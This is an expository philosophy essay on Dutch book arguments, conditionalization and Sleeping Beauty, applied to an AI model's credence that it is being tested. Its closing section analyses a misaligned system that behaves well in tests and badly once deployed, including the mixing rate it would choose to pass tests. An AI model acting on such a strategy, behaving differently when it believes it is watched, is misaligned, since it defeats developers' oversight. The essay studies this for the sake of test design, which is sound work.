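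| True state | Notice in instructions | Notice in customer record | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test | −2 (probability 3/4) | +3 (probability 1/4) | −0.75 |
| Auditor's test | +3 (probability 1/4) | −2 (probability 3/4) | −0.75 |
| Real use | never occurs | never occurs | 0 |

The assistant follows Bayes' rule and may win three dollars in any single test, so this is not a deterministic Dutch book. But it loses an average of 75 cents per test, whoever runs the test. Its initial certainty that it is never tested does not reduce this average, which depends on how often the notice actually appears in each place. The ordinary sure loss, by contrast, would be zero. The total loss over many tasks still depends on how many of them are tests.

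The bookmaker doesn't need to know the exact frequencies. If the winning payoff were $2.01 instead of $3, the assistant would still accept, and it would lose on average as long as the developer and the auditor each used their preferred place at least 51 per cent of the time. Catonini and Lanzani prove more generally that the further the agent's credences are from any that the bookmaker's model could produce, the larger the error in that model the bookmaker can tolerate.

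One of their examples shows that learning more about the state need not expose the mistake. A startup passes or misses a series of milestones, and successes tend to follow successes, but its owners treat each milestone as independent evidence of the firm's quality. After a success, two failures and another success, an investor offers to buy the firm. After four successes, the investor instead offers a cheap loan in return for half the firm if it turns out to be bad. The owners accept either offer and lose money on average, whether the firm is good or bad. Yet a good firm passes two thirds of its milestones in the long run, as they expect, and their beliefs about its quality converge on the truth.

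An average Dutch book is a criticism from outside the agent's own opinions. Even if the bookmaker showed the assistant both bets in advance, the assistant would consider them favourable because its likelihoods are mistaken. Showing this error requires knowing how the signs of a test actually arise. Testers can know how they arise in their own tests, but often not in real use.

### Never assigning zero

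A simpler way to avoid the problem is to give positive credence to everything that could happen. Philosophers call this regularity. The statistician Dennis Lindley called a similar principle Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". If the assistant had given the notice any positive credence, conditionalization would have determined its response and Lewis's theorem would have applied. The same advice applies to hypotheses. An assistant with zero credence in being tested will keep it at zero after every observation to which it gave positive credence, however many placeholder addresses it sees.

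Abner Shimony defended regularity with a betting argument. An agent with zero credence in E will give away a ticket that pays a dollar if E occurs, because it regards the ticket as worthless. It then loses a dollar if E occurs and gains nothing otherwise. Rescorla calls this a semi-Dutch book and does not think it shows a defect, because an agent certain that E will not occur sees no risk in the trade. He also points out that regularity conflicts with conditionalization. An agent that conditionalizes on E gives zero credence to E's negation from then on, even though the negation could have been true.

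Regularity also constrains an agent with a fixed, finite model less than it appears to. Suppose that the assistant gives the notice one chance in a billion. If it gives "notice and developer's test" a credence of 0.9 billionths, its credence in a developer's test should move to 0.9 when it sees the notice. If it gives the pair 0.25 billionths, that credence should move to 0.25. A difference of less than a billionth in one prior credence therefore separates the two responses. If the assistant departs from the response its prior implies, its sure loss is less than a billionth of its wealth.

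Language models usually satisfy regularity in a formal sense, because the arithmetic of the standard output layer gives every possible next piece of text a probability above zero, apart from rounding. Every text of finite length therefore has a positive probability too. But if nothing like the notice appeared in training, its tiny probability need not reflect how such notices arise, and the ratio of two such probabilities may be a poor guide to who is running a test.

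An agent also cannot give credence to a possibility that its model cannot represent. It can set some credence aside for "something else", but that label does not determine how probable any observation would be if something else were true. The agent still has to choose how to respond to a surprise, and coherence permits many choices. A lexicographic prior does not let the agent account for possibilities outside its model, because Catonini and Lanzani assume that every state appears somewhere on the agent's list and that at least one state allows each observation.

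## Which assumptions about evidence and self-knowledge does the argument need?

Lewis's argument requires the agent to have positive credence in the observation, and the possible observations must exclude one another and cover every case. The agent must also know its own credences, start with coherent ones, have an updating policy that the bookmaker can know, and have set a price before the observation. An assistant that sees signs of a test can fail to meet any of these conditions.

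### Signs that overlap

Suppose the assistant's next task will look artificial, look like a known benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), or both. Developers sometimes build benchmarks from real customer records, so a task can look like a benchmark without looking artificial. The assistant gives "artificial only", "benchmark only" and "both" a credence of 1/3 each. It will notice exactly one feature that the task has, learn nothing more, and conditionalize on the task having that feature. If it notices that the task looks artificial, it rules out "benchmark only". If it notices that the task looks like a benchmark, it rules out "artificial only". In either case, its credence in "both" rises to 1/2.

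A bookmaker can therefore buy a one-dollar ticket on "both" from the assistant for 33 cents and sell it back for 50 cents once the assistant has noticed something. The assistant loses about 17 cents in every case, even though it has conditionalized on what it learned. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* shows that agents who conditionalize are open to such Dutch books when the things they might learn overlap. Raising the earlier price wouldn't prevent a loss, because conditionalizing would still raise the assistant's credence in "both", from 1/2 to 2/3 or from 2/3 to 4/5.

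The assistant goes wrong by ignoring how it came to notice one feature and not the other. Let x be the probability that the task has both features and the assistant notices the artificial look. Its credence in "both" should then be

$$\frac{x}{1/3 + x} \ \text{ after noticing the artificial look,} \qquad \frac{1/3 - x}{2/3 - x} \ \text{ after noticing the benchmark.}$$

If it is equally likely to notice either feature when both are present, x is 1/6 and both formulas give 1/3, so its credence in "both" should not move. If it always notices the benchmark when there is one, x is 0, so noticing an artificial look rules out "both", while noticing a resemblance to a benchmark raises its credence in "both" to 1/2. Gallow shows that a bookmaker cannot exploit any pair of responses that fits these formulas for some x between 0 and 1/3. Moving to 1/2 after either observation does not fit the formulas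 for any such x.

As before, the guaranteed loss shrinks when the signs are rare. If the assistant gives each of the three combinations a credence of 0.01 and would recognize a task with neither feature, Gallow's general construction yields a sure loss of half a cent per dollar staked. This is the gap of 1/6 multiplied by the 0.03 credence that the task has at least one of the features.

A more ordinary kind of overlap arises when the assistant can miss a sign altogether. Suppose it has a credence of 0.01 that a customer record contains a placeholder address. If it notices one, it becomes certain. If it notices nothing, it keeps its credence at 0.01. A bookmaker can pay the assistant one cent for a ticket worth $1 if the record contains such an address, then sell the ticket back at the assistant's new price. The assistant loses 99 cents if it notices a placeholder and breaks even otherwise,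 which is a weak Dutch book. To avoid this, it has to treat noticing nothing as evidence against a placeholder. If it would notice 80 per cent of such addresses, noticing none should lower its credence to about 0.002.

Lewis avoided overlaps by assuming that what the agent learns describes its whole experience in full detail. Gallow points out that someone who looks at the night sky does not learn how many stars are in view, and would be wrong to become certain that there are 1,157. Similarly, a language model can receive a fifty-page record and give an answer that does not depend on the one line revealing that it is being tested. Each run receives exactly one text, so the model seems to fit Lewis's assumption if the whole text counts as evidence. Counting it that way restores the theorem, but it means judging the model by details that may have had no effect on it.

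Overlap also creates a problem for the argument as a defence of conditionalization. Gallow illustrates it with an object that people either see in the light or feel in the dark, and the same problem arises with signs of a test. Imagine three copies of the assistant with the same prior. The first checks only whether the task looks artificial, and the second only whether it looks like a benchmark. Each faces two exclusive answers, so each must conditionalize to avoid exploitation, and a positive answer raises its credence in "both" to 1/2. The third copy notices one feature or the other, as in the original example. If it responds to each feature as the copy that checks only for that feature does, it faces a sure loss. So the credences an agent can safely adopt after a finding depend on what it might have found instead. Conditionalization, as philosophers usually state it, depends only on the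 prior and the finding, so Gallow concludes that the threat of sure loss cannot justify it.

Hild and Schoenfield reply that an agent should conditionalize on the fact that it has learned E, not on E alone. The formulas with x do this, and De Bona and Staffel consider the reply compatible with their version of the argument. Gallow doubts that agents always know what they have learned. After a brief glimpse of a distant clock, for example, a person is unsure exactly which positions of the hand the glimpse has ruled out. To conditionalize as Hild and Schoenfield propose, the assistant needs a credence about which signs it tends to notice. A tester also needs information about which signs the assistant tends to notice to call its response to one sign incoherent.

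### Unplanned changes of mind

The bookmaker has to know before the observation whether the agent's later price will be too high or too low. In *Against Conditionalization*, Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1989) object that reasonable people often change their minds in ways nobody could have predicted. In their example, an agent is nearly certain that a race between two evenly matched runners will end in a tie, and gives each runner a 0.0017 chance of winning. It then learns only that one of them won. Conditionalizing would make the two equally likely to have won. Instead, the agent decides that it must have given too little weight to motivation, and favours the runner who needed the prize to save his daughter's life.

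An assistant might respond to a "Test Customer" record in the same way. Before the task, it would have paid 90 cents for a called-off bet that it was in a simulation. When it sees the record, it reconsiders how often employees leave such names in live databases and will pay only 50. Bacchus and colleagues would not call this irrational, because they think it is a mistake to decide once and for all what evidence signifies before seeing it.

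The usual reply is that the argument concerns plans, not individual changes of mind. De Bona and Staffel write that a bookmaker cannot exploit an agent whose plan is unknown, or one that plans to conditionalize but fails to do so. The argument therefore constrains only the agent's present credences and plans, which concedes a good deal to the objection. A tester who observes one surprising drop from 90 cents to 50 has not yet identified the agent's policy, so has not found the kind of incoherence the theorem describes.

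Bacchus and colleagues also object that an agent able to foresee the whole series of bets would refuse it by simple logic, whatever its credences. This is a good objection to the idea that the agent will actually lose money. It is weaker against Ramsey's reading, on which the bets only reveal that the agent assigns two different values to the same thing.

A trained network seems less able than a person to change its mind in unplanned ways, because its parameters also determine how it reconsiders. Its response may still be partly random, since developers usually have language models choose words partly by chance. Gallow notes that an agent that picks its new credences at random escapes the Dutch book. But randomness helps only if it hides the direction of the error from the bookmaker, who can work with a safe underestimate of the error's size.

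Testers' knowledge of the policy from outside may still not be enough, because Lewis's bookmaker must not know anything the agent does not. If testers can predict the assistant's responses but the assistant cannot, the testers' profit could come from their better information.

### Knowing one's own credences

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, count a loss as sure only if the agent is in a position to foresee it. For example, if a neurosurgeon secretly alters someone's brain and a bookmaker profits from the change in that person's credences, the bookmaker has not exposed any incoherence. They then ask what happens when an agent can foresee its pattern of updating but may not know which credences it has ended up with.

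Their example uses a fair coin. The agent's credence in heads is 0.5, and it will rise to 1 if the coin lands heads but stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Its expected future credence is therefore 0.75, which violates reflection. A model that recognized every test but learned nothing from the absence of one would show the same pattern.

An agent can have this pattern for two reasons. Zollman and Dorst's unstable agent always knows its own credences but abandons a certainty. Beforehand, it is certain that it will recognize heads, but after tails it has a credence of 0.5 that the coin landed heads and it failed to notice. Their non-introspective agent never stops believing that it would recognize heads, but it cannot tell what its credence is. If it knew that its credence was 0.5, it would know that the coin had landed tails.

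They test both agents in three betting arrangements. In the first, the agent posts prices at which the bookmaker can buy or sell. Before the toss, the bookmaker buys a one-dollar ticket on heads for 50 cents, and the agent ends up losing 50 cents however the coin lands. If the agent later posts a price of a dollar, the coin has landed heads and the bookmaker collects the dollar. If the agent posts 50 cents, the coin has landed tails, and the bookmaker sells the agent two worthless tickets at that price.

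In the second arrangement, the bookmaker proposes the bets and can react to the agent's answers. It buys ten tickets on heads from the agent for a total of five dollars, and after the toss it offers to sell one back for 99 cents. Only an agent that is certain of heads will accept, and the other nine tickets then pay out to the bookmaker. If the agent refuses, the bookmaker sells it twenty tickets for a total of ten dollars. The agent loses $4.99 after heads and five dollars after tails.

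In the third case, the bookmaker must decide on every bet in advance and cannot react to what happens. It can still exploit the unstable agent by betting before the toss on a possibility that the agent has ruled out but will later consider possible. It cannot exploit the non-introspective agent, because after the toss that agent is either certain of the truth or no worse informed than before. The agent therefore expects to do at least as well by making any decision after the toss as by making it before.

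| Betting arrangement | Unstable agent | Non-introspective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent posts prices | Sure loss | Sure loss, unless it learns its credence from its own price |
| Bookmaker offers bets and reacts | Sure loss | Sure loss, unless it learns its credence from its own refusal |
| Bookmaker fixes all bets in advance | Sure loss | No sure loss |

The exceptions in the table matter for language models because a language model reads what it has already written. An agent that sees itself post a price of 50 cents can work out that the coin landed tails and withdraw the price. This stops the bookmaker, but it also ends the violation of reflection. Zollman and Dorst therefore conclude that an agent that violates reflection either stops doing so once it acts in a revealing way or is open to a Dutch book. Once the assistant has written that a simulation is 50 per cent likely, it could use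 that answer as evidence if it knew which inputs lead it to give such answers.

The argument assumes that the agent's actions reliably express its credences. If they do so only roughly, an agent that accepts an even bet cannot be sure that its credence was at least 0.5, and it can remain ignorant of its own credences. The ordinary notion of a Dutch book also no longer applies. Zollman and Dorst give the example of an agent with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails whose actions are subject to chance. It will sometimes refuse one of the two bets, so it loses on average but not for certain. They suggest ignoring the noise and judging the underlying credences, but leave open what the bookmaker should then be allowed to learn from the agent's behaviour. A tester who samples a model's answers faces the same difficulty and can usually show at most an average loss.

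### Agents that are already incoherent

Conditionalization divides one earlier credence by another, which makes little sense if the earlier credences contradict each other. Bacchus and colleagues add that an incoherent agent can never become coherent by conditionalizing, and that its only reasonable course is to "convert" to better credences. De Bona and Staffel take a less drastic approach and ask how much an agent's updating plan adds to the sure loss it already faces.

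In their example, two agents called Jane and Clara start with the same incoherent credences. Put in terms of tests, each has a credence of 0.9 that the next task will contain a sign of a test and 0.1 that it will not. But each gives only 0.4 to "a sign and a simulation" and 0.4 to "a sign and a real task", which add up to 0.8 when they should add up to 0.9. With stakes limited to one dollar per bet, a bookmaker can take a certain 10 cents from either agent, whatever she plans to do next. If the agents saw a sign and updated by simply dividing by 0.9, they would give 4/9 to a simulation and 4/9 to a real task, which add up to 8/9 instead of 1.

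If she sees a sign, Jane plans to move her credence in a simulation to 0.5, while Clara plans to move hers to 0.3. De Bona and Staffel compare these plans with the coherent credences closest to those Jane and Clara hold, measured by total change. One such set raises both credences of 0.4 to 0.45, which gives a simulation a probability of 0.5 given a sign. Jane's plan fits this and adds nothing to her loss, while Clara's adds 13 cents to hers.

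De Bona and Staffel use "tolerant conditionalization" for having an update plan that adds nothing to the agent's guaranteed loss. Here it allows any credence in a simulation from 4/9 to 5/9. For a coherent agent it is the same as ordinary conditionalization, and an incoherent agent that follows such a plan ends up coherent. A plan can match the agent's earlier conditional credence and still add to the loss. Clara's would add 13 cents even if she had also held a conditional credence of 0.3 beforehand, which her plan would match. De Bona and Staffel don't regard tolerant conditionalization as a strict requirement, because an agent that discovers the source of its incoherence should correct that mistake directly.

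When a sign is rare, tolerant conditionalization can permit almost any response to it, even if the assistant's credences are only slightly incoherent. Suppose the assistant gives the sign a credence of 0.01 and its absence 0.99, but gives only 0.0004 to "a sign and a simulation" and 0.0004 to "a sign and a real task". Rounding small probabilities could easily produce such figures. The smallest correction that restores coherence raises the last two credences by a total of 0.0092, split in any proportion. The assistant may therefore plan to adopt any credence in a simulation from 0.04 to 0.96 on seeing the sign, although its initial sure loss is less than a cent per dollar staked.

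### Why responses alone cannot show incoherence

The remaining assumption is that the agent had prices before the observation. Suppose a tester knows only what the assistant believes after each of several observations, E₁ to Eₙ, exactly one of which will occur. After observing Eᵢ, the assistant is certain of it and has coherent credences Qᵢ. Choose any positive weights wᵢ that add up to one, and define a prior as the weighted average

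$$P(X) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(X).$$

Since Qᵢ gives Eᵢ a credence of 1 and every other observation a credence of 0, this prior gives Eᵢ a probability of wᵢ and "H and Eᵢ" a probability of wᵢQᵢ(H). Therefore

$$P(H \mid E_i) = \frac{w_i\, Q_i(H)}{w_i} = Q_i(H).$$

The assistant responds exactly like an agent that started with P and conditionalized. This holds for every choice of weights, so the responses don't determine how rare each observation was supposed to be.

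A reconciling prior can also be absurd. Suppose the assistant's credence that it is in a simulation is 0.1 after seeing a "Test Customer" record and 0.9 after seeing any other record. If the prior gives these observations probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, its credence in a simulation is 0.892, and it treats the name "Test Customer" as strong evidence of a real task. Testers could show that this opinion is inaccurate, but an agent that holds it can update coherently.

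Bacchus and colleagues make a similar point about people. Prior probabilities are hard to determine, so one can always explain a change of belief by supposing that the person has revised their prior. De Bona and Staffel build this leniency into their definition, which counts an agent without the relevant conditional credences as conditionalizing if some probability function agrees with the credences the agent does have and fits its plans.

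If an agent has declared no prior, a table of its credences after different signs is therefore not evidence of incoherence, however erratic it looks. The tester also needs at least one credence from before the signs appeared. The easiest to ask for is the assistant's overall credence, before the task, that it is in a simulation, which must lie between the lowest and highest of the later credences. If the assistant says 0.2 beforehand but would say at least 0.4 after every possible record, no assignment of probabilities to the records can make its answers consistent. A bookmaker can then buy from it, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the task is a simulation, and sell the ticket back for at least 40 cents whichever record appears. A tester can make the same comparison partway through a task, by comparing the assistant's credence after it reads its instructions with its possible credences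 after what it reads next.

Comparing the assistant's earlier credence in a hypothesis with its expected later credence rarely reveals a mistake about one rare sign. Suppose the assistant gives a credence of 0.01 to the placeholder address appearing, and its credence in the hypothesis moves to 42/990 when no such address appears. That case contributes 0.99 × 42/990, or 0.042, to its expected later credence. If its earlier credence was exactly 0.05, its credence must move to 0.8 when the address does appear. But if it reports its earlier credence to the nearest percentage point, "5 per cent" could mean anything from 0.045 to 0.055, and any response from 0.3 upwards fits that report. To detect the error, the tester needs the assistant's earlier price for the called-off bet, and training may never have given it a stable one.

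## What changes when an agent is run many times without memory?

A developer may run one model thousands of times, some in tests and some in real use, and each run usually begins with no memory of the others. The model's uncertainty about whether it is in a test is then partly uncertainty about which run it is in. Suppose a developer gives an assistant the same refund request 1,000 times, 900 of them in tests. If the assistant has these figures but nothing in its input shows which run it is in, its credence that it is in a test should be 0.9. This assumes that an agent should divide its credence equally among the positions in the world that its evidence leaves open. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, calls this principle self-locating indifference and notes that it is widely accepted.

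The question becomes harder when the number of runs depends on something the agent doesn't know, because the agent then has to decide whether the fact that it is running is evidence about it.

### The Sleeping Beauty problem

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. She knows the procedure but can't tell which day it is when she wakes. The question is what her credence in heads should be at that point. Halfers answer 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once and so has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

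A thirder knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will fall from 1/2 to 1/3, which violates reflection. A bookmaker could profit from this by buying a ticket on tails from her for 50 cents on Sunday and selling her one for 67 cents on Monday, but only if he does not repeat the Monday offer on Tuesday, since a second purchase would put her ahead after tails. The offer itself is then a sign that it is Monday, so he would be profiting from knowledge that she lacks, which Lewis's rules forbid.

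*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) sets out a fairer book against halfers, which Christopher Hitchcock described in 2004. On Sunday, the bookmaker sells Beauty a bet for 15 that pays 30 on tails. At every awakening, he sells her a bet for 10 that pays 20 on heads. A halfer considers each bet fair. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 on the first bet and gains 10 on the second. If it lands tails, she gains 15 on the first bet and loses 10 at each of the two awakenings, so she loses 5 overall in both cases.

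This assumes that Beauty follows causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about, and so considers only the bet in front of her. Evidential decision theory also counts what a choice indicates. If Beauty buys the bet now, she very probably buys it at any other awakening too, so she expects to lose 20 after tails and gain only 10 after heads. An evidential Beauty therefore refuses the bet even with a credence of 1/2. Arntzenius (2002) had already noted in *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty* that an evidential agent would calculate differently, and Draper and Pust used the point against Hitchcock's Dutch book in 2008. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers by arguing similarly that causal decision theory is unsuitable for this problem.

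### Four ways to price the same ticket

Now suppose a developer tosses a fair coin and runs the assistant once after heads and three times after tails, with the same input each time. All the runs share one account. In every run, a bookmaker offers a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed tails. If the assistant buys at price x whenever it runs, its average gain, calculated before the toss, is

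$$\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12 \cdot 3(1-x),$$

which is zero when x is 0.75. The policy breaks even at 75 cents, although the coin is fair, because the assistant buys three winning tickets after tails and only one losing ticket after heads.

During a run, a thirder assigns tails a credence of 3/4 and a halfer assigns it 1/2. An agent can combine either credence with either decision rule.

| Credence in tails | Purchases the run takes into account | Highest price it will pay | Open to a sure loss? |
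|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Its own | $0.75 | No |
| 3/4 | Those of all runs | $0.90 | Yes |
| 1/2 | Its own | $0.50 | Yes |
| 1/2 | Those of all runs | $0.75 | No |

An agent with credence 3/4 in tails that takes its other runs into account sees a 3/4 chance of gaining 3(1 − x) dollars and a 1/4 chance of losing x, where x is the price of the bet, so it will pay up to 90 cents. If the bookmaker charges 85 cents, the agent loses 85 cents after heads and makes 15 cents three times after tails, or 45 in all. Before the toss, while the agent's credence is still 1/2, the bookmaker also has it bet 65 cents on heads at even odds. Its total is then 65 − 85 after heads and 45 − 65 after tails, so it loses 20 cents either way.

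The agent with credence 1/2 that considers only its own purchase errs in the other direction. It values the ticket at 50 cents, so it will sell one for 60. It then gains 60 cents after heads but loses 40 cents three times after tails, for a total of $1.20. If it has also bet 90 cents on tails at even odds before the toss, it ends up with 60 − 90 cents after heads and 90 − 120 cents after tails, a loss of 30 cents either way.

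The other two combinations avoid a sure loss because their calculations agree with the one made in advance. With credence 1/2 and every run counted, the calculation is the formula above. With credence 3/4 and only one purchase counted, the expected gain is ¾(1 − x) − ¼x, which is half the value in that formula. Either agent therefore accepts a bet in its runs only if accepting it in every run would at least break even on average, by the odds it had before the toss. Its bets before the toss meet the same standard, so its combined bets can't lose money on both heads and tails. Briggs proved a general version of this result in 2010. The number of runs must be counted exactly once, in either the credence or the consequences. The agent that will pay 90 cents counts it in both, and the one that will sell for 60 cents counts it in neither.

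An agent's exposure to a sure loss here depends on how its updating rule and its decision rule fit together, so neither rule is faulty by itself. A tester who finds that the assistant will pay up to 75 cents therefore cannot tell whether its credence in tails is 3/4 or 1/2. Bradley and Leitgeb concluded in 2006 that credences and betting odds can differ in cases like this. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* rejects that diagnosis and argues that a halfer can be open to a Dutch book without being irrational.

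Unlike the sure loss from mishandling a rare observation, the sure loss from repeated runs without memory doesn't shrink with an observation's probability, because the assistant observes nothing unexpected and has at least one run in which to bet whatever happens. The hypothesis that there are extra runs may still be improbable. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.001 that its developer is conducting a large test campaign, with 1,001 runs instead of one. If it keeps that credence in every run and considers only the current run's bet, it will sell a ticket that pays a dollar if there is a campaign for 0.2 cents each time. Combined with a bet made beforehand at the assistant's own odds, these sales can guarantee a loss of 99.7 cents. That is far more than the price of any one of these tickets, but only about a thousandth of what the assistant would owe on them if there were a campaign.

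None of this happens if the agent runs the same number of times under every hypothesis. If the developer had run the assistant three times after heads as well, the ticket price would have been 50 cents under all four combinations.

### Runs that can tell themselves apart

An agent sometimes learns which run it is in, for example from a dated log. Suppose an assistant has credence 1/2 in tails, divided equally among the three runs that would follow. If it learns that this is the first run and conditionalizes, its credence in heads rises to 3/4, because it had given 1/2 to heads and only 1/6 to the first run after tails. A bookmaker who bought a dollar ticket on heads from it for 50 cents before the toss can now sell the ticket back for 75, so the assistant loses 25 cents however the coin lands. There is only one first run, so evidential decision theory doesn't prevent the loss. Draper and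 Pust proposed a Dutch book of this kind against halfers. It fails against "double halfers", who keep their credence at 1/2 even after learning which awakening this is, and against the agent that gave tails 3/4, whose credence returns to 1/2.

Conitzer found a more troubling case for evidential agents, in which the awakenings differ only in appearance. Beauty wakes on both days, again without remembering the first. One coin makes Monday's room white or black, and a second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. If she wakes in a white room, three equally likely sequences remain (white then grey, white then black, and black then white), so her credence should be 2/3 that the second coin landed "opposite". Halfers and thirders agree on this. Before the experiment, the bookmaker sells her a bet for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin landed "grey". In every white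 or black room, he sells her another for 24 that pays 33 if it landed "opposite". If she accepts them all, she loses 2 however the coins land.

A causal agent refuses the second bet because its expected payout, 22, is less than its price. An evidential agent in the white room reasons that she would make the same choice in the black room, because the two situations are symmetrical. She therefore expects to gain 18 with probability 2/3 and lose 24 with probability 1/3, an average gain of 4, so she accepts. Her mistake is a selection bias. She counts the black-room purchases that accompany a white room, where the bet wins, but leaves out those in the "black then grey" case, where the bet loses, because the white walls have ruled that case out.

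Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening. Conitzer shows that without this assumption, agents who follow evidential decision theory can be Dutch-booked whether they are halfers or thirders. Runs of a language model seldom receive identical text, since details such as a customer's name or the date differ. Conitzer's argument also requires that a choice at one awakening be evidence about the choice at the other. This seems plausible for runs of a single network, which share all their parameters, as long as the differences between their inputs are irrelevant to the decision.

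### Should belief follow earlier evidence?

The halfer's thought that Beauty has learned nothing resembles Schwarz's principle that an agent should not revise a belief in response to information it had rationally considered irrelevant to that belief. In one of his examples, you spend a week building a perfect duplicate of yourself and your surroundings. You and the duplicate then have the same experiences and apparent memories, so your evidence seems neutral about which of you is the original. Many philosophers think your credence that you are the original should fall to 1/2. Schwarz thinks you should remain confident, because you knew all along that the duplicate would exist and never thought this cast doubt on who you were.

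Schwarz supports this with a simple Dutch book. On Monday, you pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if you once went to school. By Saturday, you are unsure whether you are the new duplicate, who never did, and you sell the ticket back for 60 cents. Schwarz concedes that the bookmaker may not profit overall, since he might have to make the duplicate the same offer. In a second argument, someone with a lump in his neck could commission 100 duplicates of himself whose lumps are all benign. If he then divided his credence equally among the 101 people he might be, he would become confident that his own lump was benign, although nothing relevant to his health had happened.

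Adam Elga takes the opposite view of duplicates. In his example, a villain called Dr Evil learns that someone has created a perfect duplicate of him, and Elga concludes that Dr Evil should become unsure which of the two he is. A more general view holds that rationality depends only on an agent's mental state at the time, so its past beliefs don't directly constrain its present ones. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) therefore rejects diachronic Dutch book arguments. Timothy Williamson holds that forgetting is not irrational. Schwarz replies that the norms of updating govern how a belief state should develop, so the later agent need not have access to the earlier state. He argues that a creature stitched together from one-second segments of different rational people would satisfy every norm for a single moment, but nobody would call it a rational agent.

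How this applies to a language model depends on what counts as the same agent. Suppose a tester saves the assistant's conversation halfway through a real task and continues 99 copies of it in a simulation. Each continuation remembers starting a real task. Schwarz's argument relies on the duplicate not being a continuation of the original person, but these conversations all inherit the same earlier state in the same way. His principle therefore gives the assistant no obvious reason to remain confident that it is the one still dealing with a customer.

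Schwarz's treatment of erased memories fits ordinary runs better. In his example, a treasure lies in one of three chests, and someone opens one chest on Monday and another on Tuesday. If you see the treasure, that person resets your mind overnight to the state it would have been in had the chest been empty, so your final belief can't depend on what you saw. Schwarz prefers the answer that you should plan for this and keep a credence of 1/3 in each chest, as if you had learned nothing. A model whose runs all start from the same parameters is in a similar position with respect to its earlier runs.

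Another of Schwarz's cases involves the same kind of counting as the coin and the three runs. A coin with a 99 per cent chance of heads decides whether you or your friend Pedro will be split into 99 people. If it lands heads, Pedro is split; if tails, you are. Afterwards, 100 people wake in separate rooms, and you see that you are not a Pedro. If you count the people who could have your evidence, there is one after heads and there are 99 after tails, which offsets the coin's bias and lowers your credence in heads to 1/2. Schwarz would keep it at 0.99. In the assistant's case, his reasoning would keep its credence in tails at 1/2. That credence is safe from the bookmaker's original offers only if the assistant takes its other runs into account, while a credence of 3/4 is safe if it doesn't. We therefore can't use the Dutch books to choose between the two views of belief until we have settled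 the decision rule.

### Concealing tests from an AI system

A developer may want the model to be unable to tell which run it is in. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, model a developer who does not know whether an AI system shares the developer's aims. The system chooses between a good action and a bad one, first in N tests and then, if the developer deploys it, in real use. An aligned system prefers the good action. In real use, a misaligned system gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. It gets nothing directly from the tests, and nothing if it is never deployed.

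If the system can recognize tests, it will behave well in all of them and badly afterwards, so the tests are worthless. If it cannot tell the runs apart, it has to take the good action with the same probability γ in every run. Suppose the developer deploys it only if it passes every test. A misaligned system that always behaves well will reach deployment and lose 1, while one that always behaves badly will never get there. Its expected payoff is

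$$\gamma^N\big[(1-\gamma)R - \gamma\big], \quad \text{which is largest at} \quad \gamma = \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}.$$

If R is 1, a misaligned system's best γ is 0.25 with one test and 0.45 with nine. The system behaves better in each test when there are more tests, but its chance of passing all nine is less than one in a thousand. As the number of tests grows, the developer becomes almost certain to detect it.

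The developer can also use tests to improve a misaligned system's behaviour. Suppose the good action is worth 1 to the developer, the bad action is worth −1, and R is 3. If the developer commits to deploying any system that behaves well in at least just under three quarters of a large number of tests, a misaligned system will behave well slightly more often than that, both in tests and in real use. The developer then gains about 0.5 on average from deploying it. This requires a binding commitment. If deploying a misaligned system were worthwhile anyway, the developer would deploy it regardless of the test results, and the system would have no reason to behave well. Without commitment, the developer can do no better than if it deployed only aligned systems.

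Randomizing the number of tests can create the same uncertainty in a system that remembers its earlier runs, and Chen and colleagues show that this works equally well with commitment. Without commitment, it achieves nothing, because a system that remembers passing the maximum number of tests knows it is in real use and takes the bad action. The developer therefore won't deploy the system at that point unless they already trusted it enough to deploy it without tests.

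These results assume that the system knows or can infer how the tests work, that the developer can recognize a bad action, and that the system follows the best strategy as judged before the first run. The last assumption depends on how the system's decision theory is paired with its rule for assigning probabilities to which run it is in. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) showed that causal decision theory with the thirder rule is compatible with such a strategy. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) showed the same for evidential decision theory with a form of double halving, and they classified which combinations meet the weaker requirement of avoiding Dutch books.

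Compatibility does not guarantee that the agent finds the best strategy. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) distinguishes the strategy that is best in advance from an equilibrium, in which the agent never prefers to change its action. If a causal agent has to pass all of two or more tests, always taking the bad action is an equilibrium, because behaving well in one run would gain it nothing when it would still fail the others. An evidential agent would expect its other runs to change too, and could do better by sometimes behaving well.

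*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that AI agents should judge their actions by the effect on expected value as calculated before any run begins, even though each run controls only its own choice. One advantage is that the agent then needs no beliefs about situations its strategy never reaches. For example, a system that fails every test has zero probability of being deployed, so evaluating its choice conditional on deployment would again require dividing by zero.

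Uncertainty about whether an agent is being tested can also change what causal decision theory recommends. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in an opaque box only if it predicts that you will leave a second, smaller prize behind. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both, because your choice can't alter what is already in the box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that you might be a simulation run by the predictor, in which case your choice determines whether it fills the box. An assistant that suspects it is being tested has a similar reason to behave well, since its choice may affect whether the developer deploys it.

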